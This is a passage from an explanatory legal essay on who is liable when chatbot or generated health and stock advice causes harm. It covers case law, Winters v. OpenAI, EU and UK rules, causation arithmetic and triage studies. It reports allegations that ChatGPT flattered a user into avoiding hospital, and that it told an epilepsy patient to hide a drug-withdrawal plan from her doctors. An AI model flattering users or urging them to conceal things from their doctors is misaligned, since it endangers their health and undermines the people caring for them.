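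The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the tip was a service unrelated to the qualities of the printed copy. It left national courts free to award damages if the publisher was at fault.

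*Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) reached the opposite result. A Bonanza Air Lines plane crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964, killing everyone on board. Jeppesen had published the crew's approach chart, which showed the route from above and from the side in two drawings that seemed to be at the same scale but were not. The chart's words and numbers were correct, but the Ninth Circuit still treated it as a defective product because a chart is meant to let a pilot grasp the figures at a glance. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court held Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a dangerous approach procedure that the government had designed.

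The Ninth Circuit reconciled these rulings in *Winter* by likening a flight chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. A pilot landing in bad weather has no time to question a chart, whereas a reader can weigh a book's advice, compare it with another book or ignore it. On this reasoning, a maker can be strictly liable for a technical tool that people follow mechanically, but not for ideas that people read and judge. The distinction is not clear-cut, because the two mushroom pickers probably followed their guide about as faithfully as a pilot follows a chart.

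### Which side generated advice falls on

The health site's lawyers would argue that "it is muscle strain" is a sentence that a reader can doubt as easily on a screen as in a book. They could also cite *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), which concerned software that scored the risk of releasing defendants before trial. A man on pre-trial release had allegedly committed a murder, and the victim's mother sued the foundation behind the scoring system. The Third Circuit held that the system was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because its output was information and recommendations.

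The patient's lawyers would reply that the site works like an instrument, because the reader entered symptoms and received a result, much as a pilot reads a heading from a compass. The judges in *Winter* themselves suggested that software might be a product if it fails to yield the result its makers designed it for. The reasons for strict liability also fit, since the company can test its system on thousands of questions before launch, while a reader sees only one answer and cannot know how often the system is wrong.

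Another difference from *Winter*, which may matter more than either comparison, is that the health site has no separate author for a patient to sue. Putnam avoided liability partly because someone else had written the book, and the ruling did not protect a careless author. If a court excused the site from checking its content, as *Winter* excused publishers, it would be extending a rule about other people's work to the company's own output.

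A third possibility is that the answer is a service, like a consultation, rather than a book or a chart. Doctors do not face strict liability for a wrong diagnosis, so their patients have to prove negligence. This is a reasonable argument, and OpenAI now makes a version of it. Its weakness is that software applies the same design to everyone, whereas a person providing a service exercises judgement about an individual.

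Many courts have avoided choosing a single label. In the federal litigation over social media and teenage mental health, the trial judge examined each feature of the apps separately in 2023, asking whether it resembled a physical product or the expression of an idea. Under that approach, a claim over the health site's missing check for danger signs has a better chance than one over the words "muscle strain", which are much more like the mushroom guide. The stock notes are even more like it, since the site sends every subscriber the same text, which they read as they would a newspaper.

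### The rulings in *Garcia*

The first important American ruling on chatbots took roughly this approach. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after months of conversation on Character.AI with a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The chatbot had asked him to stay faithful to it. His parents had taken away his phone, but he still managed to send the chatbot a last series of messages. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the conversations contributed to his death.

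In May 2025 Judge Conway let most of the case proceed, including the product claims about the app's design. On negligence, she found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control by releasing the app to the public. Rinkerman notes that the judge also allowed a claim of negligence per se, based on a Florida statute against the online exploitation of children.

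The duty ruling could help the patient more than the product ruling. It does not depend on a contract or payment, so it could cover a free site. The site's operator can also easily foresee that some people who type in symptoms will be seriously ill. But the case involved a child and a chatbot designed for emotional attachment, and Conway ruled before anyone had to prove the allegations.

OpenAI's denial of a duty to warn is stronger in the Florida State University shooting case than it would be in a medical case, because the woman suing over the shooting is suing over what a third person did. In the embolism case, the health site was answering the reader who had the embolism.

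### What a negligence claimant has to prove

Negligence has four elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

American judges often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose the health site answers a million questions a year, and one answer in 50,000 leads a reader to ignore a serious illness, at an average cost of $180,000. That makes 20 cases and $3.6 million of harm a year. A filter for dangerous combinations of symptoms that prevented half of these cases would avoid $1.8 million of harm, so a site that refused to spend $100,000 on it would look careless. These figures are illustrative, and a real claimant would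 need the site's records to estimate them more accurately.

It is less clear whose conduct a court should use as the benchmark. The site would want the standard of a reasonable website, which might require little more than a warning and some testing. Winters's lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. They have some support from *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which New York's highest court held that an unlicensed chiropractor who offered treatment had to show the skill of people who offered it lawfully. A physician told about calf pain and breathlessness would quickly think of a clot, so the choice of standard could decide the health case.

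A claim for negligent misrepresentation is based on a false statement. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has separate rules for physical and financial harm. Under section 311, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when another person reasonably acts on it. The section also covers people who are not professionals and people who give advice for free, so it is probably the best basis for a claim against a free health site.

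A publisher that vouches for its accuracy takes on more legal risk. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California woman slipped in shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. The appeals court rejected strict liability but let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because the seal implied that the publisher had examined the shoes. By the same logic, a site that advertises "medically accurate answers" would have trouble claiming an ordinary publisher's protection from liability.

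### Why trading losses are harder to recover

Section 552 of the *Restatement* covers financial loss and is much narrower. The defendant must have supplied the false information in the course of business, and the claimant must belong to a limited group that the defendant meant to guide. The restriction follows from the economic loss rule. A physical injury normally affects a few people, but one wrong number can cost everyone who reads it money, as well as the people who trade with them. If all 5,000 subscribers in the stock case had bought as much as the claimant, they would have lost $100 million in total, about 83 times the site's annual revenue.

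A New York court applied this thinking to an electronic service in *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987). Gregory Daniel paid for access to a Dow Jones news database and lost money trading on a report about a Canadian company, which did not make clear that its prices were in Canadian dollars. The court dismissed his claim, reasoning that a subscriber to the database had no closer a relationship with Dow Jones than a newspaper buyer has with the publisher. The Ohio Supreme Court had taken the same view a year earlier in *Gutter v. Dow Jones*, where a reader had bought bonds because of a mistake in the *Wall Street Journal*.

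*First Equity v. Standard & Poor's* (1989) is even closer to the stock case, since the publisher sold a reference work to investors. A subscriber relied on its inaccurate summary of the terms of some convertible bonds. The Second Circuit rejected the negligence claim, partly because the user of a summary can best judge whether a trade is worth the cost of checking the original document. The stock subscriber could have checked the company's published accounts for free before spending $50,000.

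These rulings are a serious obstacle for the stock claimant, but the claimant can distinguish them in two ways. Dow Jones and Standard & Poor's made occasional slips in reporting real facts, whereas the stock site sold text that it knew nobody had checked, from software known to make things up. A judge might see that as recklessness, which can support a fraud claim even when the economic loss rule blocks negligence. Subscribers also pay the site $20 a month, and if the subscription terms or the advertising promise verified figures, they can sue for breach of contract, which normally covers purely financial loss. The site would probably rely on its own terms, if they disclaim accuracy.

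A personalised financial chatbot would be in a weaker position than the stock site because it gives each user a recommendation based on what they say about their savings, instead of addressing thousands of readers at once. That comes much closer to the special relationship missing in *Daniel*, whether or not the operator has registered as an adviser.

American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for financial loss unless the product also injures someone or damages other property. The stock subscriber would therefore lose such a claim even if a court held that machine-written notes were products.

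### *Winters v. OpenAI*

The main test of these claims for medical advice is the suit Scott Winters filed in San Francisco in July 2026. He had used ChatGPT since June 2024, first for general questions and later for his own health. Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), his complaint, alleges that the GPT-4o model interpreted his test results, drew up a dosing schedule for supplements and told him which antidepressant to take. None of his allegations has been tried.

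On 8 June 2025 Winters became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Emergency medics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and approved of him staying in a recliner. When church members urged him to go to hospital, it praised his choice as "incredibly brave". It suggested that his condition would not be serious until he had had another eight to ten episodes.

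On 13 July, Winters suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". Doctors found clots in both lungs and attributed them to his lack of movement. They also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. He therefore alleges that the advice both delayed his treatment and helped cause the illness, while the reader in the health case could allege only delay.

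The first of the suit's eight claims is strict liability for defective design. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater. The defects Winters alleges include ChatGPT's memory of past chats, its human-like manner and its tendency to flatter users. He also complains that OpenAI had built software that refused requests for copyrighted material but did not use it to end dangerous medical conversations. This is the best part of the design claim because it points to a safer alternative that the company already had.

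The second claim is strict liability for failing to warn of dangers OpenAI knew or could have known about. Winters argues that a small label telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes was not enough, and that reminders to see a doctor grew rarer as the conversations went on.

Winters's third and fourth claims repeat the design and warning complaints as negligence, so they could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product. They rest partly on a 2024 safety document for GPT-4o, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of health uses and emotional over-reliance needed more research. He also cites a study that tested ChatGPT Health on 60 invented patients, collected 960 responses and found that it missed more than half of the emergencies. The study is weaker evidence than the safety document, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after his embolism.

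The fifth claim is negligence per se. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes carelessness if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. The defendant then has to show that it took care. Winters relies on the ban on unlicensed medical practice and on the newer law against AI systems that imply they are licensed. The AI law is a weak basis for the claim because it took effect on 1 January 2026, nearly six months after his embolism. The ban on unlicensed practice is more promising, but in *Brown v. Shyne* the New York court ruled that the missing licence was not itself evidence of negligence, because it was not what had hurt the patient.

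Winters's sixth claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The law allows a private claimant to get money back and an injunction, but not compensation for an injury. Winters had paid for ChatGPT only since June 2025, so the injunction matters far more than a refund. He wants OpenAI to end conversations when someone needs immediate care, refuse requests for diagnosis, destroy GPT-4o and suspend ChatGPT Health until outside auditors find it safe. A judge would probably hesitate over the broadest of these orders because they would affect millions of people who are not part of the case.

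In the seventh claim, Winters sues Sam Altman personally. He alleges that Altman took charge of safety checks before GPT-4o's release and cut them from months to days so that OpenAI could launch a day before a competitor. Someone who voluntarily takes over a safety task can be liable for doing it carelessly. But Winters will need internal records to prove that Altman took over the checks and was careless with them.

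The eighth claim is for invasion of privacy under the California constitution. Winters argues that ChatGPT interfered with his freedom to think for himself about his health, whereas plaintiffs in privacy suits normally complain that a company collected or disclosed information. This claim is the most novel of the eight and looks least likely to succeed, because a court that accepted it would have trouble separating manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

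Parts of the complaint seem to come from other cases. The passage on consumer expectations is about "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which Winters does not claim to have had, and several claims rely on statutes that let an estate sue on behalf of someone who has died. His lawyers can correct these mistakes, but OpenAI may use them to seek dismissal of parts of the suit.

Much of the design case would not apply to a small health site. Winters exchanged hundreds of messages with a product that remembered him and adopted the language of his faith. The hypothetical reader asked one question and got one answer, so memory and flattery played no part in the harm. The reader would have to rely on negligence and, for the design claim, on the missing check for danger signs.

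### Other medical suits against OpenAI

The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026 in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of drugs on the day he died, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). They also accuse the company of practicing medicine without a license and want ChatGPT Health paused. OpenAI may argue that Nelson chose to misuse drugs, an argument it could not make against Winters.

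David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, alleges that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He says it helped him choose medications and gave him instructions on doses, CBS News reported in October 2026.

The suit over the Seattle engineer with epilepsy may have the clearest link between advice and harm. *אל תספרי לרופא* (גואטה, 2026) reports that the 31-year-old feared her anti-seizure drug was affecting her English before job interviews that would decide whether she could stay in the United States. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from the drug over 25 days, told her to hide the plan from her doctors and encouraged her to continue after she began having seizures. She died in February 2026.

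According to The Next Web, OpenAI told the website Futurism that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as the only influence on people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. In the epilepsy case, it said that the woman had used a version that is no longer available and that newer ones respond better in urgent situations. A claimant could use that second reply to argue that a safer design was possible. American rules of evidence often stop claimants from using later improvements to prove fault, but California's Supreme Court has held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability.

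OpenAI's main legal defence so far is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would leave claimants with negligence. It has argued this in a group of suits in San Francisco, most of them about suicide and mental health. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined 12 suits into one proceeding and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported this and two claimants opposed it. *Winters* has since joined the group, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026).

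*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that by 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product. One ruling on that question could affect all 33 suits. If the families win it, claimants could also argue that a smaller publisher's site built on a similar model is a product.

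### The new EU Product Liability Directive

EU legislation has settled part of this argument. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules that the Court applied in *Krone*, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, including AI systems and software used online without installation. It also covers free software if the supply is commercial, as with an ad-funded health site. The operator of a site launched before that date can argue that the old rules still apply, although a substantial later change to the software may bring it under the new ones.

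A business that markets software under its own name counts as its manufacturer, even if another company built it. The health site would therefore be liable as the manufacturer. The model developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

However, one recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, states that information is not a product and lists media files and e-books as examples of content outside the rules. The health site would argue that its answer is information, just like the horseradish tip. The patient would reply that the tip existed independently of the newspaper, whereas the software generated the answer. The patient seems to have the better argument, because the Directive expressly includes AI systems, and including chatbots would achieve little if everything they produced were exempt. The stock notes look much more like e-books, so they may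 fall outside the rules.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but several presumptions can help. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, or if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If medical device law required the health site to be assessed as a medical device and it never was, the patient would have a good argument for the second presumption, without having to explain how the model works.

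Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is at least likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence will not help much when a model makes things up, because the whole industry knows that models do this.

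The Directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but not pure financial loss, so the stock subscriber would get nothing from it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, and in some countries these include claims for financial loss. A European subscriber has to rely on national contract and negligence law.

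### Britain and the bills in Congress

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still reflects the old European rules, and it is unsettled whether software supplied online counts as a product under the Act. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began a review of product liability in 2025.

In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, published a draft legal statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. Its main message is that ordinary private law, and negligence in particular, can deal with harm from AI without a new statute. The statement does not bind judges, but they may find it persuasive. English law treats the two kinds of loss much as American law does. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), someone who suffers purely financial loss from careless advice must usually show that the adviser took responsibility to them for the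 advice, and a note sent to 5,000 subscribers may not meet that test.

In the United States, the most direct proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design and inadequate warnings. That would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, though claimants would still have to prove a defect and causation. The bill could replace years of litigation over definitions with one national answer, but because it would cover every AI system, from chatbots to spam filters, it could also raise costs for many products that rarely hurt anyone. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse unless the current Congress passes it.

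The two hypothetical claimants' positions differ more at this step than at any earlier one. The health reader can sue for negligence and negligent misrepresentation over the $180,000 bill, and has a plausible product liability claim if the complaint is about a missing safety check. The stock subscriber who lost $20,000 probably cannot sue for ordinary negligence or product liability, and would do better to argue that the site broke a promise in the subscription contract or published the figure recklessly.

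## Proving that the advice caused the loss

A claimant with a suitable claim must still prove what the software told the reader, that the reader acted on it, that a correct answer would have led to a better outcome, and how much the difference cost. In civil cases, the claimant usually has to show that each point is more likely true than not.

### Recovering the answer

Often only the user and the company ever see a chatbot's answer, whereas a newspaper's mistake remains in every printed copy. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they could never retrieve the conversation. DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right of access to their own health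 chats.

The best evidence is two records that match, such as the claimant's screenshot and the company's server log. A screenshot alone is easy to fake, and the defendant holds the log. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop routinely deleting relevant records, which lawyers call a *litigation hold*. ArentFox Schiff advises AI developers to prepare one that covers conversation logs, training data and internal safety messages. If a company in a US federal court carelessly loses a log that nobody can replace, the judge can order measures to offset the harm to the claimant's case. If the company meant to keep the log from the claimant, the judge can tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable to the company. But a site that deletes all logs after 30 days, and first hears from a patient's lawyer in the third month, has probably broken no duty to preserve them, so a patient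 has reason to write to the site within days.

Asking the question again is a poor substitute for the log of the original conversation, because models usually generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford experiment in which two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. A chatbot told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

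The model may also have changed since the person used it. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, audited 41 models and could lock only five to a dated version. Developers can update some of the others without notice.

A claimant should therefore ask the site for the model version, its settings, the hidden instructions the site gave it, and any web pages it consulted. With these, an expert could ask the model the same question 1,000 times. If "muscle strain" appeared in 300 of the answers, that would support the reader's account and suggest that ordinary testing would have exposed the fault. If it never appeared, the reader could still be telling the truth, especially if the expert had to use a later version.

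In the stock case, a site can correct a false figure without leaving a trace on the page. Public web archives rarely capture pages behind a paywall, so the subscriber needs an emailed copy, a saved page or the revision history from the site's publishing system.

### Reliance

Timing is often the best proof that a reader relied on advice. A broker's record that the subscriber bought the shares 20 minutes after opening the note is persuasive, while an order placed the day before would end the claim. In the health case, useful evidence would include a cancelled appointment or a text in which the reader told a friend that, according to the site, it was a strain.

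A defendant can answer that people often ignore advice. In a randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, laypeople judged how urgently someone needed care, then consulted a tool and judged again. When their first decision was right and a symptom checker called Ada gave them wrong advice, they kept to their decision in 21 of 29 cases. When their first decision was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right decision in only 63 of 170 cases (37%). The health site could argue from the second figure that its reader would have stayed at home whatever it said. The reader can testify otherwise, and a jury may give that testimony more weight than the trial if it finds the reader credible.

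### The arithmetic of delay

The harder question is whether going to hospital two days earlier would have prevented the injury. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of people with the reader's symptoms suffer a severe embolism if doctors treat them promptly, and 6% do if they wait two days. Of every 100 people who wait, six have a severe embolism, and two of those would have had one anyway. The chance that delay caused the reader's embolism is therefore (6 − 2)/6, or 67%, which passes the "more likely than not" test. If delay raised the risk only from 2% to 3%, the chance would be (3 − 2)/3, or 33%, and the claim would fail.

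By this arithmetic, the careless act must more than double the risk. According to Schachtman Law, a litigator's blog, defence lawyers in toxic injury cases quickly adopted this threshold after the first edition of a reference manual for federal judges appeared to endorse it in 1994. In *Probabilistic Tort Law*, Pressman (2026) collects cases on both sides of this threshold. The shares below come from applying the same formula to the risks he gives.

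| Case | Risk without the fault | Risk with it | Share due to the fault | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *McBride v. United States* (medical care) | 15% | 30–35% | 50–57% | Full damages |
| *Manko v. United States* (swine flu vaccine) | Baseline | 3.4 times baseline | 71% | Full damages |
| *Marder v. Searle* (contraceptive device) | 3% | 3.9–5.7% | 23–47% | Nothing |
| *Renzi v. Paredes* (medical care) | 42% | 70% | 40% | Partial damages, for loss of chance |

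The health reader's case is weaker if the site can cast doubt on whether the reader would have followed correct advice. If there is a 75% chance that the reader would have gone to hospital if correctly advised, the probability that the wrong answer caused the embolism falls from 67% to 50%, which is no longer enough to prove causation. Juries seldom multiply probabilities like this, but a defence expert might.

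The formula also describes a group, while the court has to decide about one person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) distinguishes whether something can cause a disease from whether it caused a particular person's disease, and says that epidemiology mainly addresses the first question. Medical evidence about the reader could substantially raise or lower the 67%. The reader was already breathless when typing the question, so the site's expert could argue that clots had reached the lungs before the site answered. The reader's doctors would then have to explain, perhaps from scans, how two more days made the embolism worse. Scott Winters alleges that his own doctors blamed the immobility that ChatGPT had approved, which would link the advice to his injury more directly than a risk ratio does.

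Measuring the loss requires the same comparison. If prompt treatment would have cost $20,000, the delay caused $160,000 of the reader's $180,000 bill.

### Loss of chance

Under the ordinary rule, a claimant recovers full damages if there is a 51% chance that the negligence caused the loss, and nothing if the chance is 49%. Some American courts relax this rule in medical cases with the *loss-of-chance* rule, which treats a patient's prospect of a better outcome as valuable in itself. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor's negligence had deprived a man of a less than even chance of surviving cancer. The jury put the lost chance at 37.5% and full damages for the death at $875,000, so his widow received $328,125, according to FindLaw's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Embraces the Loss of a Chance Doctrine*. A Massachusetts jury can award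 damages for the death or for the lost chance, but not for both, according to the state's guidance on *Loss of Chance*.

Pressman counts 24 states that use some version of the rule, not including California and Texas. Courts confine the rule to medical malpractice, so a user suing a website would have to persuade a judge that it should also apply to a service held to a doctor's standard.

Even then, the award would depend on how the court measured the chance. In the weaker version of the health case, delay cuts the reader's chance of avoiding a severe embolism from 98% to 97%. *Matsuyama* subtracts one figure from the other and awards 1% of $180,000, or $1,800. Critics of that method instead ask how likely it is that delay caused the embolism, given that it happened. Delay raises the risk from 2% to 3%, so the probability is one-third and the award is $60,000. Their method is better reasoned,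 because the reader is no longer one of the 97 people in 100 who escaped harm.

Pressman would extend partial damages to all injury cases, including those that now win full damages. If a court used the one-third method, the reader whose risk rose from 2% to 3% would receive $60,000 instead of nothing, and the reader whose risk rose from 2% to 6% would receive $120,000 instead of $180,000. For a service used by thousands, this approach has the advantage that total damages would roughly match the harm the service caused. Under the present rule, a site that raised every user's risk by half might pay no damages.

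In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused damages to a man whose doctor had missed his cancer, although the delay had cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. German law helps some patients by presuming that a doctor's gross error caused the injury, but this presumption is part of medical treatment law and may not apply to a website.

### What the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies can prove

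Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios, including one of a pulmonary embolism, and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do. Doctors had already agreed on the right action. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

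When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and did worse at naming a relevant condition. The experiment ran from August to October 2024. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but doubt that this will necessarily help real users.

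A defendant can use the result to argue that the reader would have made the same mistake after a web search. That argument works only if a careful site would have given no answer. If the site was careless because its answer was wrong, the court should compare that answer with a correct one. Correct answers were available. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT, Gemini and the NHS 111 online symptom checker all sent a patient with a pulmonary embolism to the emergency department.

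In the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, which Winters cites, the system responded to emergencies by recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). This is the test's most quoted figure. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran the test in January 2026, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and reported it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

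Those 64 responses came from only four written cases, covering asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. The researchers classed a suspected clot in a leg vein as borderline, meaning that two levels of urgency were reasonable. The 51.6% error rate is therefore weak evidence about how often a chatbot would miss the reader's clot.

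In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the original 60 cases on six newer models. With the Mount Sinai prompt, which made the models pick one of four letters, they under-rated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, they under-rated 50%. When the models had to pick a letter for the same rewritten cases, they under-rated 21%. Every miss in the free answers was classed as "24 to 48 hours", but many of those answers told patients to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a test result was bad.

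This is a good reason not to tell a jury that chatbots miss half of all emergencies. It helps the health site much less, because its answer, "it is muscle strain", included no advice to see anyone. The milder error could also be serious here, since a reader who waited the full 48 hours would have been delayed just as long.

Tests of later models give mixed results. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI's free default model now matches its most advanced ones on the company's own health tests. But *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), based on 15,555 real health conversations in four countries, rated 33–48% of the answers about symptoms and care as high-risk. The rate rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, though it fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. Users may bring harder questions to newer models, so the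 rise does not prove the models got worse. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 answers that underestimated an emergency carried a high confidence rating, so a reader could not have used the rating to spot the error.

These studies are mainly relevant to carelessness, because they show what a company could have learned by testing its service. They cannot provide the 2% and 6% in the delay calculation, because the Oxford and Mount Sinai researchers used written cases in which nobody fell ill. An average error rate also cannot establish which answer a site gave a particular reader. A saved answer is better evidence of that, and a low error rate is no defence for a site whose log contains the wrong answer.

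### The reader's own fault

In most American states, a reader's own carelessness reduces the award, but in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC, even slight carelessness can defeat a negligence claim.

Suppose the reader had typed only "calf pain" and left out the breathlessness. The site's operator would say that no one could have spotted a clot from that. But drawing out symptoms is traditionally the clinician's job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. In the Oxford experiment, the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, so an operator should expect omissions. Follow-up questions are also ordinary for current models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues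 found a direct question to the patient in 37% of free answers.

A reader who forgets to mention a symptom deserves little blame, particularly if the site never asked about it. Someone who hides a symptom to test the machine, as one Oxford participant apparently did, deserves more blame. The health reader mentioned both symptoms, so the site's operator can only criticise the two-day wait, which the site's own answer encouraged. The operator would have a stronger case if the reader's breathing became much worse on the first evening and the reader still did nothing.

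Ignoring a warning can weaken the reader's case on causation as well as reduce the award. If the answer included the warning "go to hospital now if you are short of breath" and the reader stayed at home, the site could argue that its advice did not cause the delay in treatment. A general notice that AI makes mistakes is much weaker evidence that the reader was at fault, because it does not identify which answer to doubt. Whether such a notice can limit liability as a contract term is a separate question.

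### How much of the $20,000 the note caused

The subscriber's $50,000 of shares fell by 40%, a loss of $20,000. If the whole market fell 15% over the same period, the note did not cause $7,500 of that loss, which leaves $12,500. An expert would refine this by checking how far the share usually moves when the market does. If it usually moves one and a half times as far, the market accounts for a fall of 22.5%, or $11,250, which leaves $8,750.

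Even the rest of the loss may have nothing to do with the invented figure. The company's real accounts were public, and a note to 5,000 people probably did not move the share price. The subscriber therefore paid roughly what the shares were worth that day, and may not be able to show that the price was inflated. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), a securities fraud case, the US Supreme Court held that showing an inflated purchase price was not enough, and that investors also had to prove that the falsehood caused their economic loss.

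The subscriber's best reply is that the false figure hid the weakness that later made the shares fall. Suppose the note reported a large profit when the company had made a loss, and the shares collapsed when the losses forced the company to raise money. A true figure would have warned the subscriber of that danger. But if the shares fell because a factory burned down, the subscriber can still lose the case, even if a true figure would have stopped them from buying. English judges illustrate the point with a climber whose doctor carelessly tells him his bad knee is fit. The climber would not have gone up the mountain without that advice, but the doctor is not liable if an avalanche injures him.

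A jury could also blame a subscriber who put $50,000 into one company's shares without reading its accounts, although carelessness by the victim is usually no defence to deliberate fraud. If the subscriber learns that the figure is false and keeps the shares anyway, it will be hard to hold the site liable for losses after that point.

In the hypothetical health case, the reader can probably prove causation with a saved answer and medical evidence that the delay more than doubled the risk. The reader would then recover most of the $180,000, but without that medical evidence would recover nothing in most courts. In the hypothetical stock case, the market's fall reduces the $20,000 claim to $12,500 at most, and the subscriber may recover nothing without showing that the invented figure hid the reason the shares fell.

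## Whether disclaimers hold up

A publisher can put a notice under every answer at almost no cost, so the defendant in either invented case would probably point to one. Lawyers use the word "disclaimer" for four different things, and a notice that defeats one claim may not defeat another.

A *statement about meaning* changes how a reasonable reader understands the words. A *risk warning* describes a danger so the reader can avoid it. An *exclusion clause* is a contract term under which the reader gives up a claim or accepts a cap on it. A *denial of status* tells the reader that the adviser is not a licensed professional.

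| Kind of disclaimer | Example | Claims it can defeat or weaken | Claims it usually leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about meaning | "Software produced this figure and nobody has checked it" | Defamation and misrepresentation | Unsafe design |
| Risk warning | "Calf pain with breathlessness can mean a blood clot" | Failure to warn, and negligence in part | Unsafe design, if a safer one was available |
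| Exclusion clause | "Our liability will not exceed $100" | Breach of contract, and often negligence that causes only financial loss | Fraud, and in many places careless injury |
| Denial of status | "This is not a doctor" | Holding out | Unlicensed diagnosis and unregistered investment advice |

A disclaimer that a service is not a professional has the narrowest effect. It helps rebut a claim that the service posed as one, which is why Character.AI relies on its in-chat warnings in its defense against Pennsylvania. It does not help a service that does a professional's work without claiming the title. A "not investment advice" notice at the foot of a page does not take a business outside the Advisers Act, because the Act's definition of an adviser depends on what the business sells.

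### What the warnings did in *Walters*

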